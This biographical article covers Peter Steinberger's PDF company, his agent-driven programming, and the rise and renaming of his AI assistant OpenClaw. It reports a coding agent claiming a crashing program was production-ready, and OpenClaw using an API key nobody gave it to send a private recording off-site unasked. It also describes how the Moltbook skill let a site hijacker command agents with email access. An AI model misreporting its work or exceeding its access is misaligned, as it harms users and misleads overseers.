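# Peter Steinberger: PSPDFKit, OpenClaw and OpenAI

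## From iPhone developer to founder of PSPDFKit

Peter Steinberger (born 1986) is an Austrian software developer. Through the 2010s, programmers who build for Apple's devices knew him as the founder of PSPDFKit, a Vienna company whose code displays PDF documents inside other companies' apps. He became much more widely known in 2026 for OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people instruct through messaging apps. On his website's *About* page, Steinberger calls it the most-starred software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. He has worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since February 2026.

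PSPDFKit sold a closed-source software development kit (SDK), which is ready-made code that other companies build into their own applications. OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that lets a large language model take actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages. A large language model is an AI system trained on text that produces text and computer code in reply to instructions. Unlike PSPDFKit's SDK, OpenClaw is open source, which means that anyone may read, change and reuse its code under a public licence.

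### Early work

Most of what is on record about Steinberger's early years comes from interviews he gave long afterwards. He told the story at length in 2019 to Semaphore, which makes tools for programmers and runs a podcast, and again in The Pragmatic Engineer's *The creator of Clawd* (2026), a conversation with the software writer Gergely Orosz. The two versions agree on the outline. Where they differ, the later one tends to be the better story, which is a reason to treat its numbers with caution.

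Steinberger grew up in rural Austria and got hooked on computers at about 14, when a summer guest brought one. He worked to pay for his studies. He took a job in Vienna that was supposed to fill one month between military service and university, but he stayed about five years. On the first day his employers gave him a huge book on MFC, an older Microsoft library for writing Windows programs. He disliked it so much that he wrote his code in .NET, Microsoft's newer framework, and didn't tell them until a few months later. He supposes they kept him because what he built worked.

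Steinberger built his first iPhone app out of annoyance. He was on the Vienna subway, writing a long message on a dating site in the phone's browser, and pressed send just as the train entered a tunnel. The page froze with an error, and he lost the message because the phone didn't have copy and paste yet. He went home and downloaded Apple's programming tools. The site offered no interface for outside programs, so his app fetched its web pages and extracted the content with text-matching rules, which he knew was bad practice. He wrote to the site's owners, got no answer, and put the app on sale for about $5. He says it made about $10,000 in the first month.

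Steinberger left his job for the app, over the objections of his boss, who called it a fad. Then someone from Apple phoned him at a party at three in the morning because people had reported pictures in the app, which ended the app. He turned to freelance work. He also taught iPhone and Mac programming at the Vienna University of Technology, where he had graduated, according to *i²c Founder & Investor Talk on April 25th*, the university's Innovation Incubation Center notice for a lecture he gave there.

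### A product sold by tweet

Apple had just released the iPad, and publishers were rushing to put magazines on it. At a developer event, someone asked Steinberger to fix a magazine app that kept crashing. He found thousands of lines of code in one file, and every repair broke something else. He offered to rewrite the app in a month. The rewrite took two, and the result was mostly a PDF viewer.

Around the same time, he went to Apple's annual developer conference in San Francisco. At a party close to 2 a.m., someone introduced him as a good iPhone developer. A casual visit to a startup's office the next day turned into eight hours of interviews and a job offer. He expected the visa to take two or three months, but it took nine. Because he might have to leave any day, he could not take on long freelance projects while he waited.

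A friend who was struggling with his own magazine app then asked for the PDF code. Steinberger checked that his client did not mind, separated the PDF code from the rest of the app, and sold it to his friend. He thought other developers might pay for it too, so he turned a WordPress template into a simple static website, found a payment service by asking on Twitter, and announced the product in a tweet. Buyers got a link to a zip file of the source code in his personal Dropbox.

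In 2019, Steinberger said he thought he had sold two copies in the first week, and that about five more people had asked for missing features. In 2026, he remembered selling three copies, at about $200 each, and ten people complaining. In 2019, he said the product was making almost as much as his American salary by the time he moved; in 2026, he said it was already making more. These differences don't change the story much. A few strangers paid for unfinished code within days, and he had months with nothing else to do but finish it.

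He moved to San Francisco anyway, worked at the startup by day and on his own product at night and on weekends, and slept too little. After about three months his manager asked whether he was all right. The company told him he could not do both and gave him a week to choose. Choosing his own product also meant leaving the United States within a week, because his visa depended on the job. He sold his bed, couch and television and went back to Austria. The startup was probably Scribd, a document-sharing company in San Francisco, which an older version of Steinberger's website lists among his past employers.

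Sources disagree on when PSPDFKit began. Steinberger told Semaphore that he started the company in 2010. According to his speaker biography for Craft Conference, he had been building the product since 2010 and founded PSPDFKit GmbH, the Austrian limited company, in 2011, though the biography also dates his original code to 2011. Nutrient's *PSPDFKit*, the company's history page, also gives 2011. He most likely began selling the code in 2010 and set up the legal company a year later.

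### Why showing a PDF is hard

Businesses use PDF because a page looks the same wherever someone opens it. A clause on page seven of a contract stays on page seven, while in a word processor it may move to another page. But the format is old, its makers kept adding to it, and the early iPhones and iPads had little computing power.

Memory was the first obstacle. Steinberger told The Pragmatic Engineer that a single call to the system's drawing code could take about 30 megabytes to render a PDF, on a device with 64 megabytes in total. Two calls at once would have used nearly all of it, and the operating system shuts down apps that use too much. Preparing the next page in the background, so that turning to it felt instant, therefore required great care.

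Text was even harder to handle. When customers asked to be able to select it, Steinberger expected the feature to be easy, but it took him three months to learn how difficult it was. PDF dates from the early 1990s, before most software had adopted Unicode, the standard that gives every character its own number. A PDF may store the shapes of letters along with several layers of tables that relate those shapes to characters, and a program has to interpret the tables before it can search or copy a sentence.

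The PDF specification runs to about 1,000 pages, and following it is not enough because many files break its rules. People expect a damaged file to open if it opens in Acrobat, Adobe's own reader. Steinberger told Semaphore about a document in which PSPDFKit automatically repaired something like eight out of ten faults. Other readers rejected the saved file because of the remaining two, and customers blamed PSPDFKit for breaking it. PDFs can also contain JavaScript, which government forms use to check what people type. His team once built a working calculator as a PDF to show that their software could handle JavaScript.

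His best example is a Bible of 50,000 pages, with more than 100 links on each page, which a high-paying customer complained took four minutes to load. Steinberger had designed the software assuming that a document might hold one hundred to a few hundred links, such as the entries in a table of contents. Orosz calculated aloud that the Bible had 500,000 links, but 50,000 times 100 is five million. Steinberger said he was off by a factor of about a thousand, which fits Orosz's figure, but with five million links he was off by a factor of more than ten thousand.

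The remedy was a simple idea, to read the links on a page only when somebody needs them instead of all at the start, but it took him two months. In *How We Work at PSPDFKit*, a talk to fellow Apple developers, Steinberger (2019) explained that thousands of apps had the SDK built in and their makers expected its commands never to change. He had to replace the product's internals without breaking any customer's code.

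Steinberger sorts software by whether it is easy or hard and whether it is interesting or dull, and he put PSPDFKit among the hard and dull. This was good for business, because developers are reluctant to pay for something they would enjoy building themselves, and hardly anyone wants to spend three months working on text selection.

### Growing without investors

PSPDFKit sold to companies, but Steinberger focused on winning over their programmers. He reasoned that managers sign the contract, but developers who like a tool will argue for buying it. So PSPDFKit published detailed technical articles, and he gave everyone a full day each month to write one. He answered support requests himself, starting with the newest, because he thought a reply within five minutes felt magical, while waiting one day felt much the same as waiting two. Other engineers took weekly turns at support and wrote the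 documentation for their own features.

Some of the articles had nothing to do with PDFs. Jonathan Rhyne, the American lawyer who became Steinberger's business partner, told The SaaS Podcast that a post explaining bundle IDs, the labels that identify iPhone apps, brought in about 13,000 visitors a month. Steinberger says the company never sent cold emails, but Rhyne says they tried approaching strangers when revenue was nearing $1 million a year, and that it never paid for itself.

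For its first few years, PSPDFKit was Steinberger and the occasional freelancer. He dates the turning point to about 2014. He could stay small, sell only to iPhone developers and keep coding, which he liked best, or he could hire people and support Android, the web and other platforms. He thought an iPhone-only product would become insignificant as Android spread, so he chose to expand.

Rhyne joined that year. He had become known at developer conferences as the "iPhone attorney guy", took PSPDFKit on as a client, and then worked for it in the evenings before leaving his law firm. By Rhyne's account, the company was taking in about $20,000 a month and Steinberger owned all of it, so he had to give up part of it to bring Rhyne in. The company calls Rhyne and the third partner, an engineer named Martin Schürrer, co-founders, although the product had already been on sale for three or four years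 when Rhyne joined.

Rhyne's first big change was to replace one-time purchases with yearly subscriptions, paid in advance. Customers had previously bought a version once and received updates for some months. This made it unclear how to handle a bug reported just after a customer's support ran out, and it made hiring difficult because Steinberger couldn't predict the next month's income. Steinberger doubted the change but agreed to it. He later told Semaphore that there was almost no backlash, because business customers liked being able to calculate the next year's cost.

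Rhyne also took down the single list price. Dropbox and a student with a first app both wanted the SDK, and he saw no sense in charging them the same. Some young companies paid with a share of their revenue instead. With large firms, Steinberger says, the seller looks at the customer and guesses a number it will probably pay. He calls the process horrible but also the fairest one available for such a product. Freelancers can't afford a price that suits a corporation, and corporate purchasing departments are suspicious of one low enough for freelancers. Between a long trial, the lawyers and late payment, more than a year could pass before any money arrived from a large firm.

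Rhyne recalls revenue going from about $250,000 a year to $1 million in eight months, then to $5 million by around 2018 and $12 million by 2021. These figures are one founder's recollections rather than audited accounts, but PSPDFKit was paying about 40 people in 2019 without outside investors, which it could hardly have done on much less revenue. The company also built products that failed, including a licensing tool that almost nobody wanted and an app for maintenance crews. Rhyne blames these partly on founders who had grown restless and were unsure how big the PDF market was.

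To support devices other than the iPhone, the company had to replace the code that draws the pages. Early versions used Apple's code, which Steinberger considered buggy. The company moved to a renderer in C++, a language that works on nearly every kind of device, and built separate controls on top of it for each operating system. PSPDFKit's developers wrote on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, that the iPhone and Android versions shared about 500,000 lines of code. Nutrient describes the renderer's foundation as a modified version of PDFium, the library that Google maintains for its Chromium browser.

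The shared core also made a web version possible. Rhyne had wanted one in 2015, but his technical partners told him it would take five years. They changed their minds because of WebAssembly, a format that lets a browser run code from languages like C++ at high speed. PSPDFKit released its web product in 2017, when many developers still doubted that WebAssembly was ready, and published a benchmark that measured how fast each browser ran PSPDFKit's code. Steinberger says that Google, Microsoft and Apple all adopted the benchmark, so their engineers were in effect working to speed up his product. Rhyne remembers requests from the makers of Chrome, he thinks, and then Safari. Both men are describing their own marketing success, but their accounts agree on Apple and, more or less, on Google.

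### The 2021 deal

On 30 September 2021 PSPDFKit (2021) announced an investment of more than €100 million led by Insight Partners, a New York firm that invests in growing software companies. The company described this as its first strategic growth investment and expected it to speed up product development and pay for acquisitions. Rhyne was already chief executive. Steinberger and Schürrer were stepping back from full-time work but would "remain significantly invested".

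In his 2025 blog post *Finding My Spark Again*, Steinberger writes about selling his shares and says that Insight "acquired the majority". On his website he calls the outcome a "nine-figure exit". Rhyne says in Indie Hackers' *Building a mobile SDK and expanding it into an 8-figure-ARR portfolio* that Insight "acquired us". These accounts can all be true, since an investor can buy most of a company while its founders keep a minority. The announcement emphasized growth, but Rhyne has since told The SaaS Podcast that his two partners wanted to exit and that the company looked for a way to make that possible.

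The announcement did not break down the €100 million into new money for the company and payment for the founders' shares, and it gave neither a valuation nor anyone's stake, so Steinberger's own proceeds are unknown. "Nine-figure" matches the size of the whole deal and does not establish how much he received. It is also unclear whether he sold all his shares at once or kept some for a while.

His dates from this period are also imprecise. He introduced himself to Semaphore as chief executive shortly before Apple's conference in June 2019, and his old website lists him in that role from 2011 to 2019 and as researching new products after that. So he probably handed over the role in the second half of 2019, about two years before the deal. He also says he spent 13 years on PSPDFKit, but 2010 to autumn 2021 is eleven at most. He may be counting from his first iPhone work, counting up to a later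 sale of his remaining shares, or just rounding up. His remark that PSPDFKit had 70 people when he sold faintly suggests the later sale, because Rhyne remembers 50 people in 2021 and 100 by early 2023.

After the deal, PSPDFKit bought four other software firms (Muhimbi, ORPALIS, Aquaforest and Integrify) and then renamed the group Nutrient. Rhyne puts its yearly revenue in the high tens of millions. In the 2021 announcement, the company claimed that nearly a billion people relied on PSPDFKit through its customers' apps, but Nutrient's later history page gives the figure as more than half a billion. Steinberger would have kept the old name, which he had chosen after five minutes' thought. It followed the convention in Objective-C, then the main language for iPhone apps, of starting names with a short prefix to avoid clashes.

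### Burnout

Steinberger says he was badly burned out by the end. He worked most weekends, and as chief executive he got every problem that nobody else could solve. His co-founder phoned at five one morning to say that a big airline's planes were not flying because PSPDFKit's software was crashing. He thought the company was finished if the airline sued. He says he took the airline's app apart and found that its developers had tampered with PSPDFKit's code, which set off a licence check that led to the crash.

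He thinks burnout comes from working on something you have stopped believing in, or from too much conflict, and he had both. He blames these more than the hours. The managers fought a lot, and he now thinks it was a mistake to try to run the company democratically. He had enjoyed the early stage, when he could try wild things, but a mature product with thousands of apps depending on it needed something closer to maintenance. When he left, he had enough money never to work again but no idea what to do next, and he went months at a time without turning on his computer.

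## His return to programming with AI agents in 2025

In April 2025, after more than three years away, Steinberger resumed an old side project, a Twitter analytics tool. He had begun it in Swift, Apple's programming language, but thought it would work much better as a website. This was awkward because the web was the part of PSPDFKit he had followed least. In his interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, transcribed by Versolexis, he recalls having to ask what a "prop" was. Props are among the first things people learn about React, a popular toolkit for building web pages.

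He announced the move to web technology in May, in a post titled *A New Beginning*. He calls his time away "vibe coding" there, meaning that he followed his curiosity without deadlines. The phrase usually means having a language model write software with little inspection of the code, but by his own account he had not spent his break experimenting with AI, and the post doesn't otherwise mention it. Steinberger then wrote in *Finding My Spark Again* that his drive to build had come back and that no technology had excited him as much in a very long time. He credits a new idea in that post, but he told Orosz that the idea was years old. There may have been two ideas, since he had also started thinking about a personal AI assistant that spring.

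### The experiment that convinced him

Steinberger thinks the break helped him. Other programmers had tried the early AI tools, found them poor and stopped paying attention. He missed those tools and started with Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It writes, runs and corrects software.

He first used a browser extension to turn his project's whole code repository into a 1.3-megabyte text file. He dragged the file into Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out the company's Gemini models, and asked for a specification. Gemini produced a 400-line specification, which he gave to Claude Code. He told Claude Code to build the program and kept telling it to continue while he worked on other things. It eventually reported that the program was 100% production-ready, but the program crashed when he started it.

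He then connected Claude Code to a browser so that it could open the pages it had written. After a few more hours he had a Twitter login page and a program that did something, though not well. The result amazed him, mainly because of where he thought the technology was going. Claude Code could now test whether its program worked, which nothing had done in the first attempt, and this change shaped how he worked afterwards.

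Steinberger had trouble sleeping for months. He compares prompting to a slot machine because the results are mostly rubbish and occasionally astonishing. He got friends hooked too, and called them the "Black Eye Club" because they were also up at five in the morning. He also started a London meetup named Claude Code Anonymous. He says he has never worked so hard, which fits his view that long hours were not the main cause of his burnout.

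### Several agents at once

Steinberger described his working method in *Just Talk To It* in October 2025, and again that December in *What Changed Since May*. He starts by pasting in some ideas or a screenshot, asking the agent to read the relevant code, and adding "let's discuss" or "give me options" so that it won't start writing code. He corrects the agent's plan, mostly by pointing to parts of the project it hasn't read yet, and then types "build". Before building a tricky feature, he has the plan written down and gets a second model to criticize it, which he says improves the plan surprisingly often.

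An agent can take twenty minutes or several hours to build something, so he runs others in the meantime. In October he ran three to eight at once in a grid of terminal windows, and by the time he spoke to Orosz he was running five to ten. One usually works on a large feature while others fix small bugs or write documentation. Most of them work in the same folder, so he estimates each task's "blast radius", meaning how many files it will touch, and avoids starting several large changes together. Each agent saves only the files it edited. When a task takes longer than he expected, he stops it and asks for the status, because a delay often means that he has misunderstood something or that the design makes the feature hard to add.

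When a feature is finished, he has the same agent write tests for it and run them before he accepts the code. He also asks the agent what it would now restructure. In October, he spent about 20% of his time on this kind of cleanup, using agents for all of it. They removed duplicate code, split files that had grown too large, and updated dependencies. He lets agents choose names even when he dislikes them, because a later session will probably search for the same ones. He puts changes straight into the main version of the project, but warns that this wouldn't suit a larger team.

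The method depends on closing the loop, his term for letting an agent run and test its own work so that it can correct its errors. His best example is a Mac app that couldn't find a remote gateway, a server it was supposed to connect to, although another part of the project could. Because Mac apps are annoying to debug, he told the agent to build a small command-line tool that ran the same code as the app, and to keep trying until the connection worked. An hour later, the agent reported a wrong setting and a race condition, a fault that depends on which of two operations finishes first. He trusted the test, so he didn't read the fix.

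The trust seems reasonable in this case because there was a definite failure to reproduce and success was easy to recognize. His Twitter project, which lacked both, became slow, and his agents could not find out why. The cause was code inside the database that ran automatically whenever certain records arrived. It was in a single file whose name a search was unlikely to turn up. He solved the problem only when he thought to ask whether the system had any side effects.

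Steinberger changed some of his advice within months. In June 2025 he wrote big specifications and let a model build from them for hours, as he had with Gemini's 400-line specification, but by October he called this the old way of thinking. He also cut his long dictated prompts to a sentence or two and an image. In February 2026, on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he compared people who automate the whole process to the planners of the 1970s, who specified everything before anyone built it. He needs to play with a half-finished program to find out what he wants.

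Four months later he seemed to take much of this back. sankalp (2026), in *To-loop or not loop*, quotes his post of 7 June, a "monthly reminder" to stop prompting coding agents and start "designing loops that prompt your agents". At the AI Engineer World's Fair, as a guest in a talk by Embiricos and Huet (2026), *The Golden Age of AI Engineering*, he also favoured orchestration over managing terminal sessions by hand. This can be read as an extension of closing the loop, since a program now sends the next instruction as well as running the tests, but it is still very different from "just talk to it". The engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, thought this might be the future but was sceptical, partly because of the cost in tokens, the small units of text by which companies charge for using a model. Steinberger was working for OpenAI by then, and sankalp argues that most people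 who reacted to the post had not considered how his circumstances differed from theirs.

### From Claude Code to Codex

By October 2025 Steinberger had moved from Claude Code to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. His main reason was that Codex read more before it wrote. It would sometimes go through files for ten or fifteen minutes without producing anything, while Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus model, looked at a few files and started. He found Opus good for small edits and worse for large ones, where it missed things that he then had to repair. In December he wrote that Codex sometimes took four times as long for a comparable task and that he still often finished sooner. (He told Orosz ten times as long, so neither number is a measurement.)

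Tone mattered as well, and he could no longer stand Claude Code's messages that a program was production-ready while its tests were failing, as had happened to him in April. But Codex sometimes restructured code for half an hour and then undid everything, and now and then it answered in Russian or Korean.

His most striking comparison involves VibeTunnel, a program he had built earlier in 2025 to access his terminal windows remotely. He wanted to move a core part of it out of TypeScript because it used too much memory, but older models failed every time he tried. In December he gave Codex a two-sentence prompt to convert that part to Zig, a less common language. Codex ran for more than five hours and, he wrote, produced a working conversion on the first attempt. He later told Fridman that he'd had to change one small detail. The test doesn't show whether Codex was better than its rivals,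 because he was comparing a new model with models that were months older.

These judgments apply to the tools of late 2025 and early 2026. Steinberger joked in December that he was writing a marketing pitch for OpenAI, and he joined the company two months later. But he kept Opus for his personal assistant because he enjoyed interacting with it more, and he told Fridman that a skilled user could get good results from any of the latest models. He advised waiting a week after switching before judging.

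### Code he does not read

The December post became known for one admission, "most code I don't read". Steinberger watches the code stream past and sometimes looks at key parts. He remembers which components exist, how they fit together and where data flows, and he focuses on choosing dependencies and deciding what belongs in the program. He told Orosz that he cared a lot about the structure of a 15,000-line change that moved OpenClaw to a plugin design, but had not read every line.

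He calls this "agentic engineering", meaning that he directs the agents but stays in charge of design and testing. He considers "vibe coding" a slur, and says it is what he does after three in the morning and regrets the next day. The two differ in how closely the person attends to the work, which can't be seen in the finished code. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it disturbing that they had started to converge in his own work.

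The developer Manton Reece replied to Steinberger in *Read the code* (2026) that he reads everything AI helps him with, and that skimming code takes hardly any time. That is surely true at Reece's pace, but Steinberger works too fast for it to be true of him, so it matters whether tests can replace reading.

Tests catch only what someone thought to test. Suppose an agent writes a page that shows customers their invoices, and a test confirms that a customer can open her own. The test passes even if she can also open other customers' invoices. Having the same agent write the code and the tests makes this worse, since a misunderstanding can end up in both. Steinberger wrote in October that AI is generally bad at writing good tests. He added that the tests still help, and asked his readers whether they wrote a test for every fix.

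He told Fridman that people had not read the December post closely enough. He skips the boring parts, meaning code that moves data from one form to another or aligns a button, but he has to review code that touches the database. He also reads the pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that strangers send him, because they might contain something malicious. This rule is stricter than the one in the post, where he only "sometimes" looked at key parts. It still lets him skip boring code that accepts data from outside, which is a common place for security flaws.

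His other defence, drawn from running PSPDFKit, is that a manager has to accept code he would have written differently, and that someone can redo it if it later turns out to be slow or awkward. I think most of this applies to agents too, but not where security is concerned.

Rewriting a program after it leaks data does not undo the leak. Agents also start each session without any information about the project, as Steinberger often points out, whereas an employee remembers last month's mistake.

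### Commits, staff and finished software

Steinberger told Orosz that he had once made 600 commits in a day. A commit is a saved set of changes, which can be as large as a new feature or as small as one corrected letter. Over sixteen waking hours, that is one commit every 96 seconds, so he probably wasn't reading them closely. The count is a poor measure of how much useful software he made, particularly because he has his agents save their work in small pieces.

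He also said that he could run a company with 30% of the people. By his count, PSPDFKit had 70 when he sold, so he would need about 21. He said they would have to be very senior engineers who are comfortable delegating, and he expects them to be hard to find. An existing company would also have to reorganize first, he said. This is an expert's guess about a hypothetical company, based on his own experience of working mostly alone on new projects.

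Two studies looked at larger groups. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The study compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI, and used colleagues whose AI use had not changed to check for the general trend.

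The company roughly reached its target in the tenth month. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with use, which supports Steinberger's claim that working with agents is a skill that takes practice. Strict controls for the calendar month reduced the estimated gain from double to 1.5 times. Junior and senior staff gained about the same amount, which is harder to reconcile with his insistence on veterans. The gain was barely present in the company's old code, whereas Steinberger's own examples are nearly all new projects.

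The study also provides evidence about unread code. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, automated review overtook human review, and the humans who still reviewed increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet developers did not reverse or repair merged changes more often than before. This is mildly encouraging for Steinberger, although an undiscovered security hole would not appear in the counts of reversals or repairs. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, which leaves the exact size of the effect uncertain.

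Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied the gap between merged pull requests and products that people use. According to MIT Sloan, they concluded that AI tools make software developers substantially more productive, but that the gains don't necessarily carry through to final outcomes. They expect AI to ease the bottlenecks as it improves. The two studies are consistent, because a gain in coding can shrink before it reaches the customer. Steinberger's 30% claim concerns what reaches the customer, since a company that kept so few people would still have to release as much software as before. A hand-picked team might manage that, but he has not tried it with a company of his own.

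## How OpenClaw was built and became widely used

Steinberger had wanted a personal AI assistant since April 2025. In an early experiment, he loaded all his WhatsApp messages into GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that could process about a million tokens at once, and asked it questions such as what made a particular friendship meaningful. He sent some of the answers to his friends, who he says got teary. He dropped the idea because he assumed all the big AI companies would work on it. By November he was annoyed that the assistant still didn't exist, "so I just prompted it into existence", he told the Lex Fridman Podcast.

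The first version only passed the text of a WhatsApp message to Claude Code and sent back the answer. Steinberger says he built this in an hour and spent a few more hours adding images. Nobody can verify the hour now, but the repository makes a quick start plausible. Willison (2026) extracted every heading that the project's README, its introductory page, has ever had. The earliest dates from 11:23 on 24 November and describes a tool for relaying WhatsApp messages. By the next afternoon, the heading mentions automatic replies. Steinberger also had to build only the connection in that hour, because Claude Code already existed and could use the many small command-line programs he had written over the preceding months.

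### The voice message

Steinberger used the assistant on a birthday trip to Marrakesh, where the internet was unreliable but WhatsApp worked. He had it translate and find places to go. Once, in a hurry, he sent it a voice message about a restaurant without thinking, although he had only built support for text and images. A typing indicator appeared, and the assistant answered.

He asked the agent how it had done this. It had received a file without an extension, so it read the beginning and recognized the Opus audio format. It converted the audio with a common program called ffmpeg. It then looked for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition software, which wasn't installed. But it found an OpenAI key, which works like a password for the company's paid services, and used it to send the recording to OpenAI for transcription. Steinberger was particularly impressed that it hadn't tried to install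 Whisper, since the download would have taken too long. This was when the project made sense to him, and he concluded that a model that is very good at coding must also be good at solving problems in general.

The story rests on Steinberger's word, and he knows the steps from the agent's own explanation, which a model can get wrong. But every step is ordinary for a coding agent with unrestricted access to a computer, and Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, described much the same sequence before the interview. The episode also helps explain the later alarm about security. Steinberger was delighted because he wanted the result, but the agent had found a key that nobody had pointed it to and, without asking, used it to send a private recording to an outside company.

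### What happens to a message

A user who sees a concert poster can send a photo of it over WhatsApp and ask whether she is free that night, as Steinberger says he does. The message goes to the gateway, a program that runs all the time on her own computer or a server she rents. The gateway adds the recent conversation, notes saved from earlier ones, a file called SOUL.md that describes the assistant's personality, and one sentence about each available skill. It sends all of this to a large language model, usually one that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI runs on its own machines.

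The model can't open her calendar, but one of those sentences mentions a calendar skill. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular task. The instructions in its main file, SKILL.md, are in ordinary language and often involve running a small command-line program. The model reads the file and replies with a command. OpenClaw runs the command on her computer, with her accounts, and returns the output to the model. If the model gets the command wrong, it can read the program's help page and try again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model has an answer, which the gateway posts in the chat.

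When Steinberger announced the project's final name, OpenClaw, he contrasted this with assistants that keep people's data on someone else's servers: "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." That is only partly right, because her files stay on her machine, but whatever the model has to read, including her calendar entries, goes to the company that runs it. She can avoid this by running a model at home, but models that can run there are weaker.

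OpenClaw can also start the loop without a message, which Steinberger calls the heartbeat. At first, it was just the prompt "surprise me", sent every half hour. He says the model rarely used it but did check on him when he was in hospital for a shoulder operation.

Steinberger chose command-line programs over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services. His example is a weather service that returns temperature, rain, wind and other data. With MCP, the model has to read the whole report to find one number, whereas with a command-line program it can add a filter to the command and read only that number.

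Steinberger also gave the agent a description of its own source code and documentation, so a user who dislikes something can ask the agent to rewrite itself. He says he hardly planned this, since he was already using the agent to debug itself. For a long time, users had to download the source and build it to install the program, so every user had the code. People who had never written software began sending him changes, which he called "prompt requests". He admits that the quality reflected their inexperience, but he was pleased that they were learning how open source works.

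Few of these parts were new. Steinberger compares the agent loop to "Hello World", the first program that beginners write, and the heartbeat is the kind of scheduled task that computers have run for decades. Anthropic had introduced similar skill folders for Claude. When critics called the project glue between existing packages, Steinberger replied that by that reasoning Dropbox was just FTP, an old method of transferring files, with extra steps. Binns (2026), in *OpenClaw and Moltbook*, placed OpenClaw somewhere between modest automation and grander visions of automated workers.

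OpenClaw remembered earlier conversations, answered in apps people already used and could do nearly anything on a computer that its users could. This combination was new to most people who tried it. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that users called it "AI with hands". No large company had released an assistant with such wide access, probably because the company would have been held responsible for every leaked inbox. Steinberger says he beat the startups because they "all take themselves too serious".

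### Five names

The project had five names in just over two months. It began as Warelay, short for WhatsApp relay, on 24 November 2025. On 3 December, it became CLAWDIS, a combination of "claw" and TARDIS, the time machine in the television series *Doctor Who*. Steinberger had told his agent to name itself, which led to the joke about a lobster in a time machine. The third name, Clawdbot, came from Clawd, the agent's name and a pun on Claude. This change is usually dated to 2 January 2026, although the heading in the repository changed on 4 January. 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws* dates the release of Clawdbot to November, when the program was released as Warelay.

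Anthropic objected to the name once the project took off. Steinberger describes a very friendly email from an employee who told him to change it fast, and he credits the company for not sending a lawyer's letter, though Rudra (2026), in *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?*, wrote of "trademark lawyers". He asked for two days, then received a second friendly email saying that the lawyers were getting uneasy. On 27 January he gave up looking for a better name and chose Moltbot, a reference to the way lobsters shed their shells, because he had the domains for it.

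By then cryptocurrency promoters had been pestering him for a while. They created tokens around the project, wanted him to claim a share of the fees, which he refused, and spammed the project's chat server about every half hour. Accounts that looked official were useful to them, and the renaming let them take several. On Twitter, he had to release the old name in one browser window and claim it in another. Somebody's script took the name in the roughly five seconds between the two clicks, and the old account was soon advertising tokens and serving malware. On GitHub, he renamed his personal account by mistake and lost that name within about 30 seconds. He also lost the project's package name on npm, a site programmers use to install JavaScript software, while uploading the replacement.

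By Steinberger's account, the promoters grabbed the names the moment he let go of them and didn't break into anything, though the press called it hijacking. Either way, a familiar address now led users to malware. Friends at Twitter and GitHub helped him undo the damage, which took hours on one site and about a day on the other.

Steinberger had not slept for two nights and says he was close to crying. He nearly deleted the project: "I did show you the future, you build it." He kept it because other people had put time into it and had plans for it.

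Steinberger disliked the name Moltbot and planned the next name change in secret. He invented decoy names, watched Twitter for leaks and paid $10,000 for a business account to claim an unused handle. He also called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to ask whether "OpenClaw" was all right. The change on 30 January went mostly smoothly, although someone copied the website to spread malware. Steinberger also had to give the old domains to Anthropic and could not redirect them to the new site. He thinks this was less safe, because people who followed an old link would search for the new site and might land on a fake.

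The project's own history of these events, on its lore page, gives OpenClaw as the name that won the community's vote on 27 January, three days before anyone used that name publicly. The discrepancy probably arose because somebody replaced the old names throughout the documentation, including in accounts of past events.

### Growth and Moltbook

Steinberger traces the project's first surge in popularity to Discord, a chat service. A contributor known as Shadow offered code to connect the assistant to it. Steinberger hesitated because the program was a WhatsApp relay, but he accepted the code and put his own agent on a public server. Its only protection was a prompt telling it to obey only him. Visitors tried to hack it or watched him use it to build itself. He says people understood the project only after they had experienced it.

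On 30 January, Willison counted 114,000 stars for OpenClaw on GitHub. He reported that by 15 February the repository had 196,000 stars and 10,000 commits from 600 contributors. By 2 March it had 247,000 stars. It gained about 5,000 stars a day in the first half of February and about 3,400 a day in the second half.

A star is a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add with one click. People can star OpenClaw without ever installing it, so the count measures attention rather than use. Star History's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) put the total at 372,800 on 19 May, sixth among all repositories. Steinberger's claim to the most-starred software project can still be true, since several of GitHub's most popular repositories are reading lists and course material. Trendshift's *openclaw/openclaw* (2026) shows 394,500 stars and 2,390 contributors on 15 November, with about 80 new stars a day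 over the previous two months. Attention had faded by then, but development continued, and the project merged more than 500 changes a day over the same two months.

Some of the attention came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it at about the time of OpenClaw's first renaming, and Steinberger credits him with the idea. ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents* (2026) wrongly attributes the site to OpenClaw. Moltbook probably sped up a rise that was already under way, since it was only days old when OpenClaw passed 100,000 stars. Roytburg's *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?* (2026) ties OpenClaw's popularity to the site.

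Moltbook spread through a skill. Users sent their agents a link to a file, and the agents followed its instructions to register. The instructions also had each agent use its heartbeat to fetch new instructions from the site at intervals of four hours or more. Agents posted about automation tricks and whether they were conscious, and screenshots of them plotting against humans alarmed many people. Some wrote to Steinberger in capital letters, begging him to shut the site down. He called it "the finest slop" and suspected that people had told their agents to write the frightening posts.

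He was also relaxed about Moltbook's security, though he agreed it was very poor. He argued that the site held nothing private, so the worst outcome was a stranger posting slop in someone's name. He overlooked the instructions that agents fetched from the site every four hours. Willison pointed out that anyone who took over the site could send orders to every agent that fetched them, and many of those agents could read their owners' email.

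### The security objections and his replies

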